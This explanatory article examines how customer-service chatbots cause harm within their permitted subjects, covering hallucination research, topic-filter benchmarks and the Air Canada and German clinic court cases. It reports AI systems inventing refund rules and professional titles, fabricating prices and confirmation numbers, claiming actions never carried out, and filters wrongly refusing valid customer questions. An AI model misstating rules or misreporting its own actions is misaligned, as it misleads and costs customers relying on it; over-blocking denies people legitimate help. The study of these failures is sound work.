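# Harms that stay inside a chatbot's permitted domain

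## How a chatbot can do harm without leaving its subject

A customer-service chatbot, or assistant, is a program that answers questions from the public on behalf of a company or public body. Recent ones mostly run on a language model, which learns from a large body of text to continue a passage one word at a time. The company or public body that deploys the assistant is its operator, even if another organization built the model. The assistant's permitted domain is the set of subjects and tasks the operator has told it to handle, such as bookings, baggage and refunds for an airline. An assistant can stay inside that domain throughout a conversation and still cost the customer money.

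Suppose a woman with a non-refundable ticket falls ill four days before her flight and asks the airline's assistant whether she can get her money back. The assistant sympathetically tells her that passengers who cannot fly for medical reasons qualify for a full refund if they upload a doctor's note within 30 days of the travel date. The airline has no such rule. It offers only a voucher, and only to passengers who cancel before departure. She thinks she has plenty of time, so she doesn't cancel before the flight leaves. A month later the airline rejects her refund claim, and she can no longer get the voucher.

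She used the assistant as the airline intended. She asked a question it was built to answer, and it gave her a polite, clear answer that was false.

### What a message passes through

Before each conversation, the model reads a system prompt containing the operator's standing instructions on whom it works for, which subjects it handles and what tone to take. These instructions influence what the model does but don't guarantee that it will comply. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the British science and technology department's official record of the government's own assistant, describes a system that asks the model to ignore its training data and use only pages from the government website. The guidance for users, *About GOV.UK Chat*, still warns that AI tools can confidently give false information.

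The topic filter then checks whether a message belongs to the permitted domain and blocks it if it does not. It correctly lets the refund question through.

The system then searches the operator's documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model. Supplying source text and requiring the model to base its answer on it is called grounding. The answer depends heavily on which passages the search returns. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the GOV.UK team reports adding a layer that re-orders the search results to rank more current pages higher.

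The language model now has the instructions, the conversation and the passages, and it drafts a reply. It may also call tools, which are programs that look things up or change records, such as one that cancels a booking or pays a refund. The model only writes the request for a tool; other software carries it out. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) describe a support agent they built for a referral programme at the company T-Tech. It has seven tools, none of which can change anything. After each tool result, the model either makes another call or chooses an outcome, such as an answer, a clarifying question or a handoff to a person with authority to settle the matter.

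Some systems end with an answer check, which tests the draft against source text or rules before the customer sees it. The T-Tech agent, for example, drafts a reply, compares it with the evidence it retrieved and with its response rules, and then writes the final version.

The hypothetical airline could have had nearly all of these systems and still given the wrong answer. Its search might have returned the general refunds page, which doesn't mention illness, and the model would have supplied the 30-day rule itself. Only an answer check that looked for that rule in the source text could have stopped the reply.

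### Four kinds of in-scope failure

An in-scope failure is a harmful answer, promise or action in reply to a question inside the permitted domain. The most familiar kind is a false statement of the operator's own rules, as in the invented refund and the 2024 Air Canada case.

Wrong expert information is a false answer about medicine or law, where the operator does not make the rules and so cannot make the answer true by honouring it. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot might assure a customer that two medicines are safe together when they are not.

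An unauthorised commitment can do harm without misstating any fact. It is a statement that a customer can reasonably read as a promise by the operator, but that the operator never approved. For example, if a hotel's assistant responds to a complaint by offering a free night without the hotel's approval, the hotel must either pay for the night or break its promise.

A chatbot can also claim to have done something it has not done. For example, a shop's assistant tells a customer that it has cancelled an order, but it never sent the cancellation to the order system. The customer stops checking on the order, then receives the parcel and is charged for it.

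All of these errors appear in tests. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models from 2025 through simulated airline and retail conversations and sorted the errors in much the same way. They separated what an assistant says about the rules (policy faithfulness) from what it does under them (policy compliance), and also counted made-up data and claims about actions that never happened. Mistral-Large-3 fabricated prices and confirmation numbers. GPT-5 repeatedly agreed to an action after the customer had confirmed it, then never issued the tool call. Their list also includes disallowed actions, which in the hotel example would mean actually booking the free night.

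In-scope failures differ from three better-known problems. One is off-topic use, such as a customer getting the airline's assistant to write a school essay. Another is a jailbreak, in which a user works against the system by tricking the model into producing output that the operator or developer has forbidden, whereas the woman with the ticket was relying on the system. The third is toxic language, meaning abuse or slurs, but the reply she received was courteous throughout.

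An assistant can do well on these problems and still give wrong answers. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, all three models scored a perfect 1.00 for appropriate tone in both settings, but their scores for policy faithfulness, the share of conversations without a misstated rule, ranged from 0.49 to 0.88. A language model judged the conversations, and people who rechecked a random sample of 150 of its verdicts agreed with 89% of them, so the gap is too wide to be a grading error. The British government's assistant resisted all 508 adversarial attempts in its pilots, according to daily.dev's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*, a summary of a report in The Register. The accuracy of its answers rose from 76% to 90%, which still leaves about one answer in ten wrong in some way.

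### Why a language model guesses

The false refund rule included a doctor's note and a deadline. The best-known explanation of why a model would supply such details, instead of stating that it has no information, comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. The paper traces hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence, to two stages of the model's development.

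The trouble starts in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. A model that has seen enough text seldom makes spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares predicting birthdays to labelling photographs of pets with each pet's date of birth, which no algorithm could learn to do, however good it was.

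Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Use the model as a judge that accepts a statement as valid if it gives the statement more than a certain probability, and test it on a mixture of half true statements and half plausible errors. Its rate of mistakes as a judge then limits how well it can do as a writer:

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, roughly how far the model's probabilities stray from the frequencies in its training text. If a tenth of all true text consists of facts that the model cannot tell from fabrications, and it therefore gives each of them a very low probability, a calibrated model will produce such low-probability statements about a tenth of the time. But every true birthday has 364 equally plausible false ones, so nearly all of those statements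 will be false. In a simplified setting, the bound reduces to a rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models make few errors about capital cities, which appear constantly in the data.

An airline's rule on medical cancellations, like a person's birthday and unlike a country's capital, may appear rarely in a model's training data. Thousands of web pages contain the general form of such rules, with a medical certificate and a time limit in days, but this airline's own terms may appear on only one page or may have changed since training. The model can therefore reproduce the form very well but may make up the number of days.

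Later training is supposed to correct this, and partly does. According to Kalai and colleagues, the way benchmarks are scored limits the improvement. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 24% right against 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong, while the newer model got 26% wrong and declined to answer about half the time.

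They propose attaching a stated penalty to errors. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only above 90% confidence. This matches a refund desk's situation better than the usual scoring does. But stating the penalty does not by itself make models cautious enough. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues put such penalties into the questions for four leading models of late 2025. With a penalty of three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. An operator who writes "do not guess" into a system prompt should probably expect some effect but not rely on it.

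Models show the same tendency on medical questions. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice clinical questions and kept "insufficient information" as a choice. Every model tested chose that option in fewer than 40% of cases.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that the root cause of invented answers is a language model's architecture, not how it is scored. In their view, a model continues patterns and has no internal representation of what it knows, so only an external check on its claims, and no reward scheme, can make it hold back when it should. They report that one such check, which compares claims with a structured store of facts, stopped every false answer in their experiments.

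The claim that models lack an internal representation of missing information looks too strong. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten small open models just before each began its reply and measured whether it leaned towards answering or declining. In every model, this measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, so the models have some signal of missing information. Yet they leaned towards answering on about 27% of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the network that promote answering act in the earlier layers, while those that promote declining act later and often too weakly to reverse the result. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the 27% figure is not a reliable estimate for deployed assistants. The dispute has limited practical importance for most operators because they cannot retrain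 the model or change how the field scores it, and can only add external checks.

Adding search gives the model the real rule to work from, but Kalai and colleagues warn that it is no panacea, since a model that tends to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing. Models also make mistakes when they have the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who lives 50 metres from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive there. Many models recommend walking because short distances are usually associated with walking, and fail to account for the need to bring the car. On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. A chatbot can make the same mistake with a refund page by applying the familiar rule to a customer whose case falls under an unusual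 exception.

In the T-Tech work, an automated judge flagged 17.5% of GPT-5.5's answers for unsupported or distorted claims or for breaking a response rule when the model used ordinary keyword search over the company's documents. When Stoianov and colleagues gave it the entire collection instead, about 47,000 tokens (word fragments) in twelve files, the rate was 17.1%, so finding the right page was evidently not the main difficulty. The test used only requests that an older bot had failed to handle, so everyday rates should be lower.

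### Wrong answers that no model invented

In a live trial at T-Tech, expert reviewers found at least one error in 25.9% of the conversations they examined from the older bot, which followed set procedures, compared with 9.3% for the final language-model agent that replaced it. Although a script cannot make up a rule on the spot, it can contain a wrong rule or give a correct one to a customer whose case it does not fit.

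Outdated documents do similar damage. If the airline's website still carries last year's terms, the search returns them, the model repeats them accurately, and an answer check confirms that the reply matches the page. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that their own system's checks establish that a source supports the answer, but cannot guarantee that the source is correct or complete. They traced 8,680 factual claims from replies by human support staff and found that about a quarter lacked full support in the documents and records the assistant could reach. Around half of those gaps came from customer information that staff could see but that was missing or incomplete in the assistant's records.

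Whether the chatbot guessed the 30-day rule or took it from an outdated page matters to the airline, though not to the passenger. A stricter answer check might catch a guess, but the chatbot will keep giving the same wrong answer from an outdated page until somebody corrects the page.

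## What a topic filter checks, and what passes it

The simplest way to keep an assistant on topic is to write the limits into the system prompt, for example "answer only questions about bookings, baggage and refunds". The same model then screens the questions and answers them, and no other program checks the screening. Operators who want a separate check put a topic filter in front of the model.

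The cheapest filters measure similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on related subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The filter computes the cosine of the angle between the vector for the system prompt, s, and the vector for the customer's message, u:

cos(s, u) = (s · u) / (|s| |u|)

The filter blocks a message if its similarity score falls below a threshold. But similarity is only a rough guide to whether a request is on topic. For example, "I've broken my leg, what can I do about Thursday?" may well be a question about a refund, even though it looks nothing like a page of instructions about flights.

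A trained classifier learns the distinction from labelled examples. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, gave an early and very clear statement of the task. The filter is a function

F(S, U) → {0, 1}

where S is the system prompt, U is the user's message and 1 means off-topic. It can also return a probability, which lets the operator choose how sure the filter must be before it blocks anything.

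The work came largely from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, which wanted filters for assistants that had no users yet and so no real messages to learn from. The researchers had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and messages, half of them off-topic, and used a small part of these. They tested on 17,201 held-back pairs. Their best classifier, a cross-encoder, processes the system prompt and the message together as one text. It reached 0.99 on both precision (the share of blocked messages that really are off-topic) and recall (the share of off-topic messages that the filter blocks). Cosine similarity had a precision of 0.97 but a recall of 0.42, so it missed more than half of the off-topic messages. Instructing GPT-4o to refuse off-topic messages, with no separate filter, gave a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.97.

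Commercial tools follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* describes a check in which a language model compares a text with the operator's description of its business and returns a flag and a confidence score. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control* also receives the earlier conversation, which helps it classify messages that don't name their topic, such as "and if I do it tomorrow?" It returns either "on-topic" or "off-topic".

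### Results on harder messages

The 0.99 scores come from messages written by a language model, and people write less predictable ones. Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024), in *CantTalkAboutThis*, had two dialogue experts insert off-topic remarks into banking conversations by hand. Every model tested, including those the researchers had trained for this task, did worse on these remarks than on synthetic ones.

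*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) tested models on a public collection of requests in 150 categories, plus 1,000 requests that belong to none of them. A trained RoBERTa classifier, from the same family of small models as the best one in Singapore, caught 58.1% of the requests outside the categories. Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only the list of categories, caught 85.6%. It also wrongly rejected more valid requests, roughly 160 of 4,500 against about a dozen for RoBERTa, as estimated from the published scores. The drop from 99% in Singapore to 58% here is not a like-for-like comparison, because the Singapore classifier also had a system prompt to work from. It still suggests that an operator should measure a filter on its own customers' messages before trusting the vendor's figure.

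*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of instructions in the system prompt. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and listed in each what the assistant should handle and refuse. They then asked every assistant 3,351 plainly off-topic exam questions, and then versions of those questions that a language model had reworded to look like the assistant's normal business.

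Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% of both the plain and the disguised questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more than 99% of both. GPT-5 refused 98% of the plain questions but only 63% of the disguised ones, while Meta's Llama 3.3 (70B) refused 70% and 4%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a better guide to how widely models vary than to the refusal rates an operator would get today.

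A short reminder to go back to the system prompt, added after each question, raised Llama's refusal of disguised questions from 4% to 85% and hardly affected its handling of valid ones. But the same reminder reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of valid questions from 97% to 57%.

The benchmark, though, counts any reply to a valid question as a success unless it is a refusal, so it cannot detect harmful answers within the permitted domain. An assistant that refused every off-topic question and invented a rule for every customer who asked about refunds would get a perfect score. Lei and colleagues nevertheless cite the Air Canada case, arguing that a model which cannot recognise an obviously off-topic question lacks the control it needs for complex policies. That may be true, but a model that can recognise such questions may still lack that control. GPT-5 was good at refusing plainly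 off-topic questions, but in the tests by Cao and colleagues it was the model that repeatedly agreed to actions and never carried them out.

### Why a perfect filter would not help

The filter F(S, U) takes neither the reply nor the operator's actual rules as input. It runs before the reply is written, so it cannot check the reply against the facts.

NVIDIA's *Restrict Topics with Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM*, a tutorial for developers, states that topic control works only on user input. A question about which party to vote for gets a refusal. The filter correctly passes a customer's question about whether to cancel a subscription by phone or on the website, and the model replies with instructions. But the tutorial's configuration includes no company documents, so the model has no information about how this company handles cancellations.

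Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, prove a version of this point for guards that check an assistant's actions without access to the conversation. The proof carries over to a filter that has the question but not the answer. Let Y be 1 if the reply is true and 0 if it is false, and let p be the probability that Y is 1, given both the question U and the answer. The lowest average squared error that any filter with only U can achieve in predicting Y is

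E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | U)]

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the filter could see the answer. The second is the extra error from not seeing it. This second term is zero only if all the answers the assistant might give to a question are equally likely to be true. Better training or more computing power cannot reduce it, because the filter's input does not include the answer. If the assistant answers the same refund question correctly 99 times and wrongly once, the filter has to pass all 100 answers or block all 100.

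As a hypothetical example, suppose an assistant receives 10,000 messages, of which 500 (5%) are off-topic. Without a filter, 20% of its answers to those 500 would do harm, which makes 100 harms. The other 9,500 messages are valid questions, and the assistant answers 1% of them falsely. If each false answer counts as a harm, that adds 95, for a total of 195.

A filter with 99% recall that wrongly blocks 1% of valid questions lets through five off-topic messages, one of which leads to harm. It also blocks 95 valid questions, about one of which would have received a false answer. About 95 harms remain, 94 of them in scope. The table compares this filter with others, using the Singapore precision and recall for cosine similarity.

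| Filter (illustrative) | Harms from off-topic messages | Harms from valid questions | Valid questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 95 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity, 42% recall | 58 | 94 | about 120 |
| Trained classifier, 99% recall | 1 | 94 | 95 |
| Perfect filter | 0 | 95 | 0 |

Replacing the weakest filter with the best real one prevents 57 harms, all of them off-topic. The perfect filter leaves one more in-scope harm than the others, because the imperfect filters block one bad answer by accident.

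The filter's blocks are also wrong more often here than in Chua and colleagues' tests, where half the messages were off-topic. With only 5% off-topic, the filter blocks 590 messages, and 95 of those, about one in six, come from customers with an on-topic question.

Different assumptions would change the totals, but only extreme ones would change the conclusion. The assistant would have to give only one false answer in about 9,400 for in-scope harms to fall to the level of the single off-topic harm that gets past the classifier. The British government's assistant, after considerable improvement, was still wrong in some way in about one in ten answers, although many of those errors would presumably hurt nobody.

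### Jailbreak and toxicity filters

Many operators also run filters against jailbreaks and toxic language. Some of these check the answer as well as the question, so they have one of the two missing inputs, but they compare the text with a general list of dangers. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard series typically sort messages into fixed risk categories. An invented 30-day deadline for a doctor's note is not hateful or violent, and nobody tricked the model into writing it, so it fits none of the categories.

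Kang and colleagues compared the scope of such safeguards with the written policy of a simulated airline and found that the two overlap only in refusing forbidden requests and checking identity. The rest of the policy is mostly procedure. For example, the assistant must show the customer a full summary and get a clear yes before booking, and it must offer insurance and wait for a reply. An assistant can skip one of these steps while being polite to an honest customer.

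They also counted 43 separate requirements in the policy and found that 29 of them depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. A guard that sees only the final action, such as a booking request, cannot check those 29. The count covers guards on actions, not toxicity filters, but it shows how little of a company's policy a filter could enforce by inspecting one message for bad content.

A newer kind of guard takes the operator's own rules as input, which is an improvement but much harder to do well. Zhang and colleagues gave ten leading models and five specialised guards 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of about twenty rules, and asked which rules the conversation had broken. The best model, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. Its score fell to 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, as refund rules usually do, and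 to 12.9% when the policy used made-up concepts that could not have appeared in the model's training data. Exact matching is a strict standard, since a guard that finds three broken rules out of four scores nothing, and an operator may only need to know that something is wrong. Even so, guards with these results are far from reliable enough for an operator to leave unattended.

### Would a narrower domain solve it?

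An operator could prevent some errors by allowing the assistant fewer subjects, but not errors about the subjects it is there to handle. An assistant that never discusses baggage cannot misstate the baggage rules. But the woman who fell ill before her flight asked about a refund, and an assistant that handles refunds has to be allowed to discuss them. The models that Cao and colleagues tested handled only simulated airline or shop customers, and they still misstated a rule in 12% to 51% of conversations.

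Even a narrow domain contains questions that fall under several rules at once. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, examined 1,000 labelled cases from deployed chatbots. More than one policy applied in 47.6% of them, and those cases were about three times as likely to go wrong. Suppose a customer with diabetes asks a food company's chatbot which lunch to choose. The company allows the chatbot to describe products but forbids personal medical advice, so the right reply describes the lunches and declines to give the medical advice. A topic filter can't separate the two parts of the request because it can only pass or block the whole message.

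To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues wrote 900 such combined requests for 30 fictional companies, then split each into parts that involved a single rule. Five models failed on 2.4% to 4.2% of the single-rule parts, but on 15.9% to 49.3% of the combined requests. Longer requests produced hardly more errors than shorter ones, so length alone does not explain the difference. The team also put 90 constructed questions to three live municipal chatbots and judged 44 of the answers wrong, even though a city's own services are a fairly limited subject. They designed those questions to be difficult, so ordinary residents' questions should produce fewer errors.

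Narrowing the domain may also make filtering harder. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built a detector that examines a model's internal activity as it processes a request, not just the request's wording. They found that requests close to the permitted domain are substantially harder to separate than distant ones. On the same 150-category collection that Rodrigues and Vas used, the detector's performance dropped sharply with the smaller of the two models Shaheen and Mendelson tested. An assistant that handles only refunds will get many requests close to its domain, such as questions about travel insurance or disputed card payments.

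An operator can keep narrowing the domain until each permitted question has one approved answer. This leaves no room for invented answers, but the result is a scripted bot with the same weaknesses as T-Tech's older one.

### Running the filter on answers

A topic filter can check the chatbot's replies as well as the customer's messages. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* describes a filter that checks both questions and answers against a list of up to 30 forbidden topics. *Don't Shoot The Breeze* (2026) presents a model for customer-service chatbots that checks whether each new sentence from the customer or the chatbot continues the subject of the conversation.

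Filtering answers catches a failure that filtering questions would miss. If a bank's customer asks a permitted question about savings accounts and the reply starts discussing which shares to buy, a filter on answers can stop it. However, the filter would pass the false refund reply, which is entirely about refunds. It would also pass the correct reply, that the airline offers only a voucher. Both replies have the same topic, and the filter cannot tell which is correct because it does not have the airline's rules.

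An operator could also put refunds on the forbidden list for answers, but that would block every true reply about refunds along with the false one. Removing a subject from the permitted domain may sometimes be the right decision, but the filter would still be unable to distinguish good answers from bad. AWS tells operators not to define a topic by exception, as in "all contents except medical information", so they cannot use one entry to forbid everything outside their business.

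Products that check whether an answer is true are separate from topic filters and use different inputs. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* requires the operator's reference documents as well as the answer, and the check in NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* also compares an answer with evidence.

### What topic restriction does achieve

In the illustration, a good filter prevented about 100 of 195 harms, which is a lot for such a simple component. Topic filters are also fast; the Singapore classifiers took about 0.03 seconds per message on a modest graphics processor.

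The classifiers also gave some protection against malicious users, without special training for it, because a request for help with a crime is off-topic for almost any business. Chua and colleagues paired harmful requests from three collections with randomly chosen system prompts. One of their two classifiers flagged 99%, 97% and 86% of the requests as off-topic. The other, a cross-encoder that had done better on ordinary messages, flagged 83%, 78% and 74%. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Gandalf the Red* that a narrower use makes an application easier to defend against attacks, although restrictions in the system prompt can make answers worse for legitimate users even when the assistant refuses nothing.

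The operator must still decide how many valid questions it is willing to block. A filter that blocks messages on weak evidence will catch more off-topic messages but also turn away more customers. Chua and colleagues report that operators typically set the threshold at a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A shop might reasonably accept some off-topic conversations about pizza to avoid refusing customers with missing parcels. A clinic's assistant might need a stricter limit and a quick way for patients blocked by mistake to reach a person.

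A written domain also gives the operator a finite list of subjects the assistant will discuss on its behalf. Someone can then collect the rules for each subject, correct the outdated ones and write test questions about them. The filter doesn't do this, but it would be hard to know where to begin without a defined domain.

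## Who is liable for a chatbot's false statement

When a chatbot misstates the operator's refund policy to a customer, the operator can argue that the chatbot acted on its own, that another firm built it, or that the customer should have checked. Courts have rarely ruled on these defenses, but in the two clearest cases, one Canadian and one German, operators tried several of them and lost.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

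*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a short decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family.

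The chatbot replied that Air Canada offered bereavement fares. It added that customers who needed to travel immediately or had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline does not accept requests after the customer has travelled.

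Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38. An airline employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the two discussed claiming it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative also pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

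Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal basis for the claim. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which can arise when a seller does not take reasonable care to make its statements accurate. A claimant has to prove five things, each on the balance of probabilities.

| What the claimant must prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| The company owed the claimant a duty of care | Air Canada did, as a service provider dealing with a consumer |
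| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot allowed claims after travel, and the airline's own web page ruled them out |
| The company made the statement negligently | Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate |
| The claimant reasonably relied on it | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not |
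| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason. In the decision's best-known passage, Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own ...", and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is part of his summary of the argument, and nothing in the decision shows that Air Canada used those words. He rejected the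 argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the two flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, with taxes and charges. The airline offered no evidence of what that fare was, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380. (He also made two C$10 slips in his addition. His own components come to C$670.88.)

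### The limits of the Canadian ruling

A small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Rivers decided this one on written submissions from an airline employee and a passenger who had no lawyer, and the airline's case had large gaps.

Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the document that sets out an airline's fares and conditions, but never filed the relevant part. Rivers held that a company that raises a contractual defence has to produce the contract. *Moffatt* gives no indication of whether the defence would work for an airline that filed its tariff and pointed to a clause excluding liability for informal statements.

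The airline also gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the record does not show that the false statement was an AI hallucination, though people often cite the case as an example of one. Moffatt's chat took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an employee may well have typed the 90-day sentence into a script. This did not affect the legal result, since Rivers would have treated a fixed web page the same way. But it matters to anyone using the case to decide what to fix, because the way to correct a wrong sentence in a script is to edit the script rather than check the chatbot's answers more strictly.

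The reasoning is also open to criticism, especially on negligence. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but he didn't identify any test, review or other precaution that it should have carried out. He inferred carelessness from the false answer and from the airline's failure to explain it. That is understandable given how little evidence the airline offered. But if other courts treated every false answer as proof of carelessness, claimants would no longer need to prove negligence.

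The finding on reliance is easier to defend. Nothing in the reply suggested that the linked page would contradict it, and the reply described the procedure in enough detail that there seemed to be nothing left to look up. Some readers will still think that a careful buyer about to spend more than C$1,600 would have clicked on the link.

The damages are harder to explain. Damages for a false statement are supposed to put the claimant in the position they would have been in without it, and Moffatt said they would not have flown at the full fare. Yet the award gave Moffatt roughly what the chatbot had offered, which looks more like a remedy for a broken promise. It makes sense as compensation for a false statement if Moffatt would otherwise have claimed the reduced fare before flying, which the airline's policy seems to have allowed, but Rivers did not say this explicitly. A court in Hangzhou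 has considered the separate question of whether a chatbot's promise can bind a company under contract law.

### Three questions to a clinic's chatbot

The German case has a much fuller record of what went wrong. Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen, offers minor cosmetic treatments. Its two managing directors, who appear in public as "Dr. Rick" and "Dr. Nick", are doctors, but neither is a *Facharzt*, a specialist who has completed recognised further training and passed an examination. A chatbot on the company's website answered questions and booked appointments.

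On 3 April 2025 a user asked the chatbot whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It replied that they were, praised their expertise and offered an appointment. The user then asked which specialist title the two held, and the chatbot named aesthetic medicine. Finally, the user asked whether they were specialists, and it replied that they were specialists in aesthetic treatments. Neither man has qualified in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which is a real specialism, and the other two specialist titles do not exist.

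Aesthetify told the court that an outside contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own material, such as website texts and frequently asked questions. The other side could not confirm this, but nobody disputed that the material contained no false claim about the directors' qualifications. The website had at some point advertised other doctors at the company, some of whom had since left, as specialists in plastic surgery or dermatology. The model may have transferred their titles to the directors, but the court made no finding about the cause. If the company's account is right, the chatbot gave a false answer despite having accurate source documents, as happened with many of the answers in the T-Tech tests.

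A consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sent a warning letter a week later. Aesthetify immediately switched the chatbot off. Before turning it back on, the company added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word *Facharzt*, and a filter that suppressed the word in replies. It admitted that the answers were false and called them a regrettable technical oversight. But it refused to pay the association's €260 in costs or to sign an undertaking that would have made it liable to a penalty if the statements recurred.

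The association sued and won on every claim. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm (case 4 UKl 3/25) prohibited the three statements, threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and ordered Aesthetify to pay the €260 and the costs of the case.

The clinic stopped the false answers by filtering out the word *Facharzt* (specialist), but the filter will also suppress true statements about colleagues who are specialists. Like a topic filter, it contains no information about who holds which qualification.

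The repair did not end the legal case either. Under German law, one infringement is enough for a court to presume a risk of another, and a company normally has to sign an undertaking backed by a penalty to remove that presumption. An operator that fixes its chatbot within days can therefore still lose in court a year later.

The court's order is against the company, although DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the court as holding the two doctors liable. The directors are personally exposed only because a court could detain them if the company culpably disobeyed the order.

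### Why an easy fix counted as proof of control

The association relied on Germany's Unfair Competition Act, which forbids misleading commercial practices that could lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Unlike Moffatt, it did not have to prove that anyone had believed the chatbot or lost money. The main dispute was whether the chatbot's answers were the company's own conduct.

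Aesthetify argued that the false answers were not its own statements, because the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities and no human had decided to make those statements. The court was willing to assume that the company had no control over individual answers, but the company operated the chatbot and could limit what the chatbot told customers. As proof, the court cited the fact that Aesthetify, once it knew about the false answers, had easily stopped them by adding an instruction and a word filter. The court therefore concluded that the chatbot was a technical tool sufficiently under the company's control, and that its answers counted as the company's own.

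The Hamm court relied on a 2021 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about software that drew up contracts from a user's answers to a questionnaire. The Federal Court had treated the documents as the conduct of the company behind the software. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the contract software assembled passages that people had written in advance, whereas the chatbot perhaps did not. They considered the difference unimportant because both systems handled each request without human involvement.

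This comparison is the weakest part of the judgment. A lawyer could have read every stock passage in the contract software before its launch, but nobody can read every answer a language model might give. Similarly, the repair shows that Aesthetify could stop a false answer once it knew about it, but not that it could have found the answer beforehand. But the court only needed to establish that the company ran the chatbot and could influence it, and the repair is good evidence of that.

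Aesthetify was also responsible for any mistake by the firm that built its chatbot, because under the Act a business is responsible for the people it commissions. An operator may still be able to recover money from a supplier under their contract.

### Foreseeable questions and trusting customers

Aesthetify also argued that it could not have foreseen the false answers. The court replied that foreseeability matters when a business has to answer for a third party's wrongdoing, as an online marketplace may have to for its sellers. The rule did not apply here because a chatbot is not a third party.

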